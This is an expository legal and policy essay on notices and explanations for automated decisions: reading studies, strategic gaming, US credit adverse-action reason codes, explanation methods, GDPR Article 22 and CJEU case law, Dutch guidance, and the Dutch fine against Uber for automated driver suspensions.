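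### Whether people read and understand notices

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen studied the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. In the terms of service, 98 per cent missed a clause that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

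Even people who read a notice may not understand it. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), Aleecia McDonald and colleagues tested 749 internet users on six companies' policies in three formats, and found that no format let them reliably understand what the companies did with data. Readers of layered policies, which put a short summary before the full text, answered questions faster but less accurately than readers of ordinary prose policies. California similarly lets a business put its explanation of how the software works behind a link.

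In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues gave 764 people privacy policies in several formats, including a table modelled on food nutrition labels. The standardised formats helped people find information faster and more accurately. None of the three laws prescribes such a format.

These studies tested licences and privacy policies. Someone applying for a home has more at stake than someone installing software, so a notice in the middle of a rental application might work better than the figures suggest. The evidence is more worrying for Colorado and Australia, which accept notice through a posting or privacy policy that people may have to look for.

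People may sometimes find no notice at all. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the bias audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because each employer judges whether its tool is covered, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the rule. Businesses in California will make a similar judgement about whether their reviewers count as human involvement.

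A notice can still help people who never read it if a lawyer, journalist or union does. An advocate who sees that a care formula gives no points for dementia can press the agency to add them before anyone loses care. But to see this, she needs a notice with more detail than a list of data categories.

### Whether disclosure invites gaming

A notice detailed enough to help an honest person can also help a dishonest one. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues model this problem as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The operator publishes a rule, and each person then alters her data if a better result is worth the effort or expense to her. The operator tries to find the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

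Suppose a lender wants to approve only applicants who will repay, which are those with a true score *x* of at least 60, and it publishes a cut-off *τ* of 60. The loan is worth *b* = $500 to each applicant. An applicant can raise her score without becoming more likely to repay, for example by keeping a friend's money in her account for a day, at a cost of *k* = $50 per point. She will do it if *k*(*τ* − *x*) ≤ *b*, so everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets the loan, including those between 50 and 59, who will not repay. If the lender raises the cut-off to 70, only applicants with a true score of at least 60 will reach it, so the lender approves exactly the applicants it wants.

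However, the higher cut-off also harms qualified applicants. An applicant with a true score of 62 now has to spend $400 on tricks to get a loan she already deserved. If each point costs her $100 because she has no friend with spare cash, she would have to spend $800, so she goes without the loan. Smitha Milli, John Miller and colleagues show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that the operator's gains in accuracy come with a greater burden on qualified people, which can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

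The studies of reading suggest that some qualified applicants will never open the notice. Such an applicant who scores 65 will not know that the lender expects her to inflate her score, and the lender will refuse her. The higher cut-off is accurate only if nearly all qualified people read the rule, understand it and act on it.

Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), reply that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They ask how closely the data used by the rule are tied to what the operator wants to know, how easily people can alter those data, and whether the alterations would lead to mistaken decisions. For example, people can't change their age, and a borrower who pays off her debts raises her score but also becomes a better risk. A qualified welder who adds a keyword to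 his CV because he knows the software looks for it keeps the software from wrongly rejecting him.

This argument doesn't rule out some real cases of gaming. A patient who knows that dressing is worth three points could tell the nurse that she can't dress when she can. The agency could keep the points secret, but it could instead have the nurse ask her to put on a cardigan, which would expose the lie and still let honest patients know how they are scored.

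Later work shows how operators themselves can benefit from disclosing more. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues point out that people who cannot see a rule will try to infer it, for example from what happened to others, and may guess wrong. This makes their behaviour harder for the operator to predict, and under some conditions its decisions are less accurate than if it had published the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Lee Cohen and colleagues show that releasing some true information about a rule can improve accuracy even though it makes manipulation easier.

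These results are mainly theoretical and depend on assumptions about what people know and how hard it is to cheat. But Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested a related idea in a field experiment in Kenya (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). They built rules that classified people by their smartphone use and took account of how hard each behaviour was to change. When people knew the rules and had a reason to manipulate them, these rules performed better than ones built by standard methods.

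The risk of gaming is a weak objection to the notices these laws require. A cheat can do little with a list of data categories, and both California and Colorado let operators withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention. The objection is stronger against publishing weights and cut-offs, which would help someone like Finch far more.

### An error in one person's case

Suppose Finch's agency publishes its whole formula, so she knows in January how much the decision depends on her ability to dress herself. Before the nurse comes, she keeps a diary of mornings when she can't manage her buttons, and she asks her daughter to attend the visit. Both steps make a mistake less likely. A notice that mentioned only "daily activities" would have helped her much less in preparing.

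If the nurse still ticks the wrong box, Finch cannot learn of the mistake from the notice and may assume the visit went well until the aide stops coming.

How many errors a general notice prevents therefore depends on what causes them. Suppose that 50 of the agency's 1,000 patients would wrongly lose their care because nurses made separate mistakes on their forms. If one patient in ten reads the notice, and half of those readers prevent the mistake, two or three of the 50 keep their care. If the same 50 would lose their care because the formula ignores dementia, a single reader who persuades the agency to change it protects them all. To catch separate mistakes on the forms, the agency would do better to send each patient a copy of her recorded answers before acting on them.

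## Reasons given after a credit refusal

American lenders must give applicants reasons after refusing them credit, but don't have to let them check their data before the decision. Applicants can use the reasons to check their data and try again. Lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and the rules for doing so are now the most detailed example of ex post disclosure for automated decisions.

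### What the lender must send

Suppose Leah Brandt applies to a bank for a $15,000 car loan, and the bank's scoring software turns her down. The bank must send her an adverse-action notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. According to *Comment for 1002.9* in that commentary, the bank must notify her within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers.

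The regulation, as reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, requires the bank to put its decision in writing. The bank can include its specific reasons or tell Brandt that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask and the bank has 30 days to answer. A bank that uses all its time can keep her waiting 60 days for the reasons, even if she asks on the day the notice arrives. The Act, as reproduced by Law.co, also lets the bank give the reasons orally if its notice offered to confirm them in writing.

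The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The bank can't just cite its internal standards or tell Brandt that she failed to reach the qualifying score, according to the regulation's text on BankersOnline. The CFPB requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the bank scored, even if an applicant might not see why a factor such as the age of her car matters. But the bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against Brandt, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

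Section 615(a) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second duty if the bank relied on a credit report, a file on Brandt's borrowing that a credit bureau compiles. The bank must identify the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score (or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries). These factors explain the score, which may be only part of the bank's decision, and the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the bank's own reasons. Section 615(a) also covers insurers and employers, and employers must also send a notice before they act.

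Brandt then has 60 days to obtain more detail about the negative information, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. She can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors with the bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Neither Act requires the bank to reconsider her application, though Experian's *What Is an Adverse Action Letter?* suggests asking it to. She can also apply again, there or elsewhere, and can sue if the bank broke the law.

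One notice comes before any decision. If Brandt forgets to enclose proof of her income, the bank may refuse the application as incomplete or send a notice of incompleteness, which lists what is missing and sets a deadline. If she replies in time, the bank must evaluate the application and, if it refuses, send an adverse-action notice within 30 days. If she replies late, the bank may make her apply again, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The notice covers only missing information, and the bank has no similar duty to ask her about information that is present but wrong.

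### How a lender ranks its reasons

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose Brandt's bank lends to anyone who scores at least 200.

| Factor | Brandt | Best possible | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 80 | 68 | 62 |
| Use of credit limits | 30 | 70 | 42 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 75 | 27 | 40 |
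| Time in current job | 25 | 40 | 26 | 28 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| Total | 170 | 315 | 203 | 227 |

To rank the reasons, the bank picks a baseline score *b<sub>j</sub>* for each factor *j* and subtracts Brandt's score *s<sub>j</sub>* from it, so *b<sub>j</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>* is the number of points she lost on that factor. Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost 18 points on her payment record and 12 on her use of credit limits, so those are the top two reasons. Compared with all applicants, the top two are her use of credit limits (25 points) and the length of her credit history (20). Compared with the best possible score, the top reason is her short credit history (55 points).

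The CFPB accepts either of the two averages as a baseline, or any other method that produces substantially similar results. But the choice could decide whether Brandt gets her loan. Suppose her file includes a late payment that belongs to another woman of the same name. Without it, she would have the full 80 points for her payment record and a total of exactly 200. If the bank gives two reasons and compares her with applicants who just passed, the notice will list her payment record, where she can find the mistake. If it compares her with all applicants, she may spend a year paying off her cards and never look at her payment record. Listing a third reason would solve the problem on this scorecard, but not in a model with hundreds of inputs.

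### Reasons from machine-learning models

On a scorecard, a late payment subtracts the same number of points whatever else is in the file. In many machine-learning models, its effect depends on the other factors, so the bank has no fixed list of points to compare. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at Wells Fargo, proposes a method that starts from an approved reference applicant, changes one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value, and records how much the predicted risk changes. It does this in every possible order and averages the results for each factor. For a scorecard, the order makes no difference, and the method gives the points lost against the reference applicant.

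The order matters when factors interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which late payments raise an applicant's risk by 3 units and recent inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and high use of credit limits raise it by 4, but only when they occur together. Whichever of these two comes second in the order gets all 4 units, so each averages 2 across the possible orders, and a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

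Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this example but fail in others. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect. They do think its purposes favour comparing the applicant with a reference applicant close to the cut-off, because she wants to know why she fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger reference applicant, at the 75th percentile on each factor.

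The reasons for a refusal can depend on which reference group the applicant is compared with, even when both groups are close to the cut-off. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared each refused applicant first with a broad sample of people who had just passed, and then with those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32 per cent of refusals. Errors in the model mattered much less, since the fitted model and the true one gave the same leading reason for 93 per cent of applicants.

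One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of his credit limit. When he was compared with the broad sample, delinquency accounted for 1.87 units of his extra risk and credit use for slightly less than zero, because those people used as much of their limits as he did. The more similar applicants had all missed payments too, but used only 27 per cent of their limits. When he was compared with them, credit use accounted for 1.14 units and delinquency for 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large.

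His case also shows why it matters that a lender need not explain how a factor counted against him. When he was compared with the broad sample, the second reason was the age of his credit file. His oldest account was more than 24 years old, and in the simulation, by design, a newer file was less risky for someone with high credit use. Almost anyone reading a notice that listed only "length of credit history" would assume that his was too short.

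### What regulators now require

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB rejected the excuse that a bank's model is too complicated to explain, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The agency issued another circular in 2023 on the proper use of the regulation's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. Generic or inaccurate reason codes were not enough under the agency's guidance, according to a summary in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026).

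The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

However, the circulars only interpreted a duty in the Act and Regulation B, and that duty remains. A bank with an opaque model must still give the specific and accurate principal reasons for a refusal. The withdrawal removed a clear warning about how the CFPB would apply the rule to algorithms, which may make lenders less careful. Consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on how to do so.

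According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB's amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 and made three major changes, none of which concerns adverse-action notices. The most important is that the CFPB no longer reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as allowing claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy disproportionately excludes a protected group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using this theory in its own enforcement and looks instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

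This limits what an applicant can do with an accurate notice. Suppose rental history excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and does not predict default very well, and a bank truthfully tells an applicant that it refused her because of her rental history. On the CFPB's current reading, the Act gives her no claim unless the bank intended to discriminate. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports an objection from Better Markets, a campaign group, that the framework ignores the fair-lending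 risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons.

### Principal reasons and counterfactuals

A principal reason can be accurate and still leave an applicant unsure what to do. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, a study of more than 30 million US applications from 2018 to 2024, finds that refusal rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points when an applicant's debt payments reach half of her income. Someone who earns $6,000 a month and pays $3,120 toward debts is just over that mark. If the lender gives "debt-to-income ratio" as its reason, she doesn't learn that paying off a $130-a-month loan might be enough for approval.

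A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant the smallest change in her data that would have led to approval. To find it, a computer searches the applications that would be approved for the one, *x*′, with the smallest distance Σ|*x*′<sub>*j*</sub> − *x<sub>j</sub>*|/*m<sub>j</sub>* from her data *x*. Dividing by *m<sub>j</sub>*, which measures how much factor *j* typically varies between people, puts dollars and years on a common scale. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a company can give them without disclosing its model.

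Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that both kinds of explanation depend on choices that applicants never see. One is how to compare changes in different features on a common scale. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. Without asking which is easier for her, a lender that uses its data to equate a year with $5,000 would tell her to wait, while one that arrives at $10,000 would tell her to earn more.

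They also point out that one change in a person's circumstances can alter several entries in a lender's database. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, her income rises but her time in the job falls to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. She may not know that time in the job counts, or she may need the new job for its health insurance, regardless of how it affects her credit. An explanation can also become out of date, because lenders regularly retrain their models.

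Another problem is that the lender decides what to disclose. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could tell an applicant what changes would qualify her for a high-interest loan and leave out what she would need for a cheaper one. To give her better advice, the lender would have to learn more about her life, which would intrude on her privacy. It could also offer her many counterfactuals to choose from, but enough of them would reveal the model it wants to keep secret.

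Principal reasons are meant to justify a decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, including things she can't change, while a counterfactual is meant to guide her next time. Because a counterfactual gives the easiest change, it may conceal that the decision depended mainly on something outside her control. Brandt's bank could truthfully tell her that lower card balances would have earned her the missing 30 points, and she would still not know about the other woman's late payment.

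Some of these criticisms have answers. Wachter and co-authors suggested that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if it had since retrained its model. This would protect applicants from changes in the model, but not from changes in the economy. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* finds that refusals rose from 12.2 to 15.7 per cent of applications when the Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy in 2022 and 2023, because debt payments took up more of people's incomes. A lender could reasonably decline to promise a mortgage at last year's interest rate, though it might keep to its terms for three months.

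*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found in experiments on consumer finance that standard methods of explaining decisions often highlight factors that an applicant cannot change, or that would not alter the result if she did. It proposes ranking factors by how likely changing each one is to get her approved. This would improve recourse, but lenders that chose all their reasons this way would leave out the unchangeable factors that might reveal discrimination. They could avoid this by listing the principal reasons separately from the advice.

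### Whether the notices help

There is little direct evidence on whether refusal notices work. Freddie Mac (2022), a company that buys mortgages from lenders, surveyed 1,531 people who had been refused a mortgage in the previous four years. Those who later got one were more likely to have had a problem that could be fixed quickly, such as missing documents or a dispute over the home's valuation. Those who had not were more likely to report low credit scores, poor credit histories or too little money for a down payment. Of those who later got a mortgage, 78 per cent had gone back to the same lender.

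These results fit the idea that reasons help people reapply, but they don't prove it. The survey relied on people's memories and lacked a comparison group of people who were given no reasons. People with missing documents might have succeeded anyway, since a loan officer could have phoned them. The survey does suggest that a notice of incompleteness could prevent some refusals.

The best experiment concerns credit scores, not refusals. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2018) studied more than 400,000 borrowers of Sallie Mae, a student lender, which sent some of them messages saying they could see their score. A year later, those borrowers were less likely to have overdue payments and had higher scores. They saw reason codes with the score, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the two. The experiment shows that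 personal credit information can change behaviour, but people who have just been refused credit might react differently.

Other studies asked people what they thought of explanations. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants considered explanations that listed explicit steps more useful than counterfactuals for taking action. Experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) thought a counterfactual could help a customer check her data and reapply, but one could not see how it would help her assess the risk of discrimination.

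A refusal notice seems unlikely to show an applicant whether a lender discriminated against her. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that the reasons lenders report for mortgage refusals do not explain the racial gap in refusal rates. An applicant sees only her own notice, and even four plausible reasons can't show her how the lender treated similar applicants of another race. Regulators can make that comparison because mortgage lenders must report their decisions to the government.

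To find a mistake, a person also has to see the right file. In a 2004 report to Congress, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, described how bureaus sometimes mix up the records of people with similar names. It also considered cases in which the report a consumer gets after a refusal differs from the one the lender used. Brandt might order her report, find no late payment and conclude that the bank was right. Even people who find an error may not get it corrected. Some told Consumer Reports that they had lost disputes despite sending supporting documents (*Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports*, 2024).

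### When an applicant can try again

Despite these weaknesses, giving reasons afterwards makes sense for most refusals. When the bank turns Brandt down, she still has whatever car and savings she had before, and she can apply to another lender the same day. A hold period would not give her the loan any sooner. If she learns the reasons quickly, corrects her file and borrows the money two weeks later, she may have lost only two weeks' use of a car. The lender also avoids the cost of consulting every applicant before it decides.

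This argument holds only if the second application is assessed fairly. Another lender may buy the same faulty report, so Brandt could be refused five times because of one mistake. Each application can also add an inquiry to her file, and many inquiries can lower her score. She should therefore see the reasons before she applies again, but the rule lets the bank wait until she asks for them and then take another 30 days to provide them. Scoring software can usually produce the reasons within seconds of the score, so the bank could send both together.

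The argument is weaker when a bank takes away credit that someone already has. If it cuts the limit on Brandt's credit card, it may wait up to 30 days to notify her. She might discover the cut when a garage declines her card and keeps her car, and she might miss a week's work before she learns the reason.

Giving reasons after a refusal fails most clearly when the thing the applicant wants to buy will soon be gone. The FTC recognised that a person with an error in their credit file may lose a home, and that the right to dispute the error may come too late for that transaction. The couple who lost their home three days after a refusal could still have used reasons given on the day of the refusal, because the mistake was the bank's. If the mistake had been in a credit bureau's file, and the bureau had taken its full 30 days to investigate, they would have needed the reasons almost four weeks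 before the refusal.

A faster correction would help, such as the "rapid rescore" Experian mentions, in which a mortgage lender can have an applicant's score updated quickly after she pays down some debts. Buyers can also use an existing rule to get reasons earlier. If someone asks a lender whether she would qualify for a mortgage, and the lender evaluates her information and says it would not approve her, the CFPB treats this as a refusal that requires an adverse-action notice. A couple refused this way in January who start looking at homes in April would get the reasons for that refusal well before the later decision that could lose them a home, but they would still be unprotected against a mistake that entered their file in March.

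## EU and UK law on automated decisions

The EU's GDPR restricts when an operator may leave a decision entirely to software, whereas American credit law lets a lender refuse credit this way as long as it gives reasons afterwards. The GDPR also requires a general notice, usually before the decision, and an explanation on request, usually after it. It does not automatically delay a decision while the person waits for an explanation or contests the result.

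### How Article 22 works

Suppose Jonas Weber, who lives in Cologne, applies online for a €5,000 loan and the lender's software refuses him. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Article 22 covers the refusal only if it counts as a decision, rests solely on automated processing, and has a legal or similarly significant effect on Weber.

Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit changes someone's legal position. Refusing a loan does not, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities treat a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of significance. Reversibility matters only in deciding whether an effect is significant. Once Article 22 applies, the person affected has the same rights whether or not anyone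 can undo the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many decisions. It does not apply if a loan officer reads an applicant's file and makes up her own mind, even if she looks at the automated score. But EU guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so the article still applies if a clerk confirms every refusal without reading it.

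The operator may still leave such a decision to software if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the operator also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

Weber's lender would probably rely on the contract, and would then have to show that automation was necessary. Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if less intrusive means would achieve the same goal effectively. They give the example of an employer that needs automation because it receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot sift them by hand. Necessity would be much harder to show for a lender with 40 applications a week and two loan officers.

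An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not specify when the operator must provide these safeguards. The lender could invite Weber's comments before refusing him, but it would also comply by hearing him afterwards. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which the GDPR does not list. A European counterpart of Finch's agency would probably decide under such a law, so her protection would depend on the safeguards her own parliament had included.

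### What the person learns, and when

Articles 13, 14 and 15 use the same words to require the operator to disclose its use of automated decision-making under Article 22 and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. The articles differ in when the duty arises.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets | Does the decision wait? |
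|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When the operator collects data from the person | Notice of automated decision-making and its logic | No |
| Article 14 | Within a month of getting data from someone else, or sooner if the operator contacts the person or passes the data on | The same notice, and the source of the data | No |
| Article 22(3) | No time fixed | Human intervention, a chance to comment and to contest | No |
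| Article 15 | On request at any time, with an answer in one to three months | The person's own data and information about the logic | No |

Weber gets the Article 13 notice with the application form. But the lender also buys his credit file from a bureau and can score it long before it must send him an Article 14 notice. That notice, which lawmakers meant as a general warning, may therefore reach him along with the refusal.

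Most people use the Article 15 right of access after something has gone wrong, but Weber could use it earlier. If he asked the credit bureau for his data and score in January, he might find a mistake before applying for the loan in March. No other GDPR disclosure can be both early and specific to him, but he would have to think to ask. According to PPC Land, a news site that covers data law, the Dutch data protection authority surveyed 1,480 residents and found that almost two in five did not know of their right to human intervention.

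A loan applicant who waits until he is refused to ask for an explanation faces long time limits. Suppose the lender refuses him on 1 March and he asks the same day. The lender has until 1 April to answer, or until 1 June if the request is complex and it tells him about the extension within the first month. If he then contests the decision, the same limits apply again, and he may not learn the outcome until 1 September. He could save three months by contesting on 1 March, but he would have to do so without knowing the lender's reasons.

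Meanwhile, the refusal stands. Article 18 lets a person demand that an operator restrict its use of data while it checks the data's accuracy, but this would not help Weber, because a lender that cannot use his data cannot lend to him either. A suspended driver could argue that the platform must stop relying on a disputed record, but Article 18 does not require it to reopen his account. A regulator can temporarily ban processing, and a national court may be able to grant an interim order. Both remedies require someone to learn of the decision and persuade an official to act before the harm is done.

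### The dispute over a right to explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a specific decision, even after it is made. They based this partly on the drafting of Article 22(3). The European Parliament had proposed adding an explanation to the article's safeguards, but the final law mentions it only in the preamble. They also relied on Articles 13 to 15, which share the same wording and refer to "envisaged" consequences. If that wording limits Article 15 to information about the system in general, as it limits the notices under Articles 13 and 14, a person who asks after the decision gets no more than the notice already contained.

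Selbst and Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it is meaningful to the person who receives it and enables her to use her rights. Weber cannot seriously contest a refusal if he knows only that the lender considers income and payment history. In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists in the GDPR* (2017), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued for a right to "legibility", which combines transparency with comprehensibility. They read the GDPR to mean that a person should be able to understand by herself how a system works and how an operator has used it.

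The dispute is about whether a phrase that appears in three articles must require the same information in each. The drafting history is good evidence that lawmakers deliberately left explanation out of Article 22(3), but weaker evidence about Article 15, because what counts as meaningful can depend on what has already happened. A general description may be all that anyone can give a week before the decision, but a week afterward it omits most of what the person wants to know.

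### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union first had to settle who owed the explanation. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

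On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. This puts the duty to explain on the credit bureau, in this case SCHUFA, which has the information. Without the ruling, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling is less helpful where a lender combines the score with many other factors, because the bureau can then deny that the lender draws strongly on it.

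The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the court held that Article 15 entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people need to understand a decision before they can effectively comment on or contest it.

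The ruling largely settles that people are entitled to an explanation, but not to disclosure of the model. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. It suggested that an operator might comply by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. That resembles a counterfactual explanation, so it could fail to reveal a mistake in the customer's file, as it would have in Brandt's case.

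Operators cannot refuse a request just by claiming trade secrecy. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The case, which concerned a phone contract, had reached the Court of Justice in 2022, so the explanation would probably come too late to help the applicant get the contract.

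### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published draft guidance on explanations of automated decisions and invited comments until 26 May. According to PPC Land, the draft distinguishes between a general explanation, which an operator normally gives in advance, and a specific one, which it must give to anyone who requests access or uses the safeguards of Article 22(3). The authority thus resolves the old argument about identical wording by making the content of an explanation depend on when it is given.

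A specific explanation has to cover the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, such as weights and intermediate steps, and how the data led to the outcome. This is more than an American lender has to disclose. Under the draft, the explanation should also be in plain language. In one of the bad examples, an applicant reads that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the better version, he reads that the amount he asked to borrow mattered most. The authority follows an Amsterdam court in advising against words such as "may" and "possibly", which leave the reader unsure what happened.

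A Finnish man asked why software had refused him a loan and discovered that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. An ordinary list of principal reasons might never have revealed this. He could see the discrimination because the lender's model used sex and native language directly. Discrimination through a proxy, such as postcode, would have been harder to spot.

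The authority cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. For a simple model, the operator can describe the actual steps. In the draft's example, a house price is €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre, so anyone can redo the sum. For a large neural network, methods that estimate how much each factor contributed may need further information alongside them. For the most opaque models, the authority knows of no sufficient method. It also does not accept a language model's account of its own decision, because the model cannot inspect its own parameters.

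An operator therefore has to find out before deploying a model whether it will be able to explain the results. A lender that discovers after a refusal that nobody can explain it has already broken the rule. This may be the most useful part of the draft, because a duty to explain decisions afterwards then affects which software operators choose to make them. The draft also lets operators limit an explanation if they can demonstrate a concrete risk of manipulation or a genuine trade secret, but they must still explain as much as possible and tell the person what they have limited and why.

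### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to their work. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered information for drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automatic disconnection from the platform. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority investigated. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for the transfers.

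The authority imposed the third fine, of €824,990,000, in a decision of 17 August 2026 for incidents between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings, without any human involvement. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the supposed fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The software might not distinguish a driver who took a detour around a closed bridge from one who was cheating.

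The authority based the fine on two provisions, as EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* sets out. Uber had broken the ban in Article 22, and it had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, as Article 13 requires. Better notices would have helped a little. A driver who knew that the software looked for detours could have photographed the closed bridge. But Article 13 would not have entitled him to a warning that the software suspected him, or to a day's delay while he sent in the photograph. A human reviewer might have given him both. (The EU's separate rules on platform work add protections of their own.)

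Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed a case before any such suspension became permanent, and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 across Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

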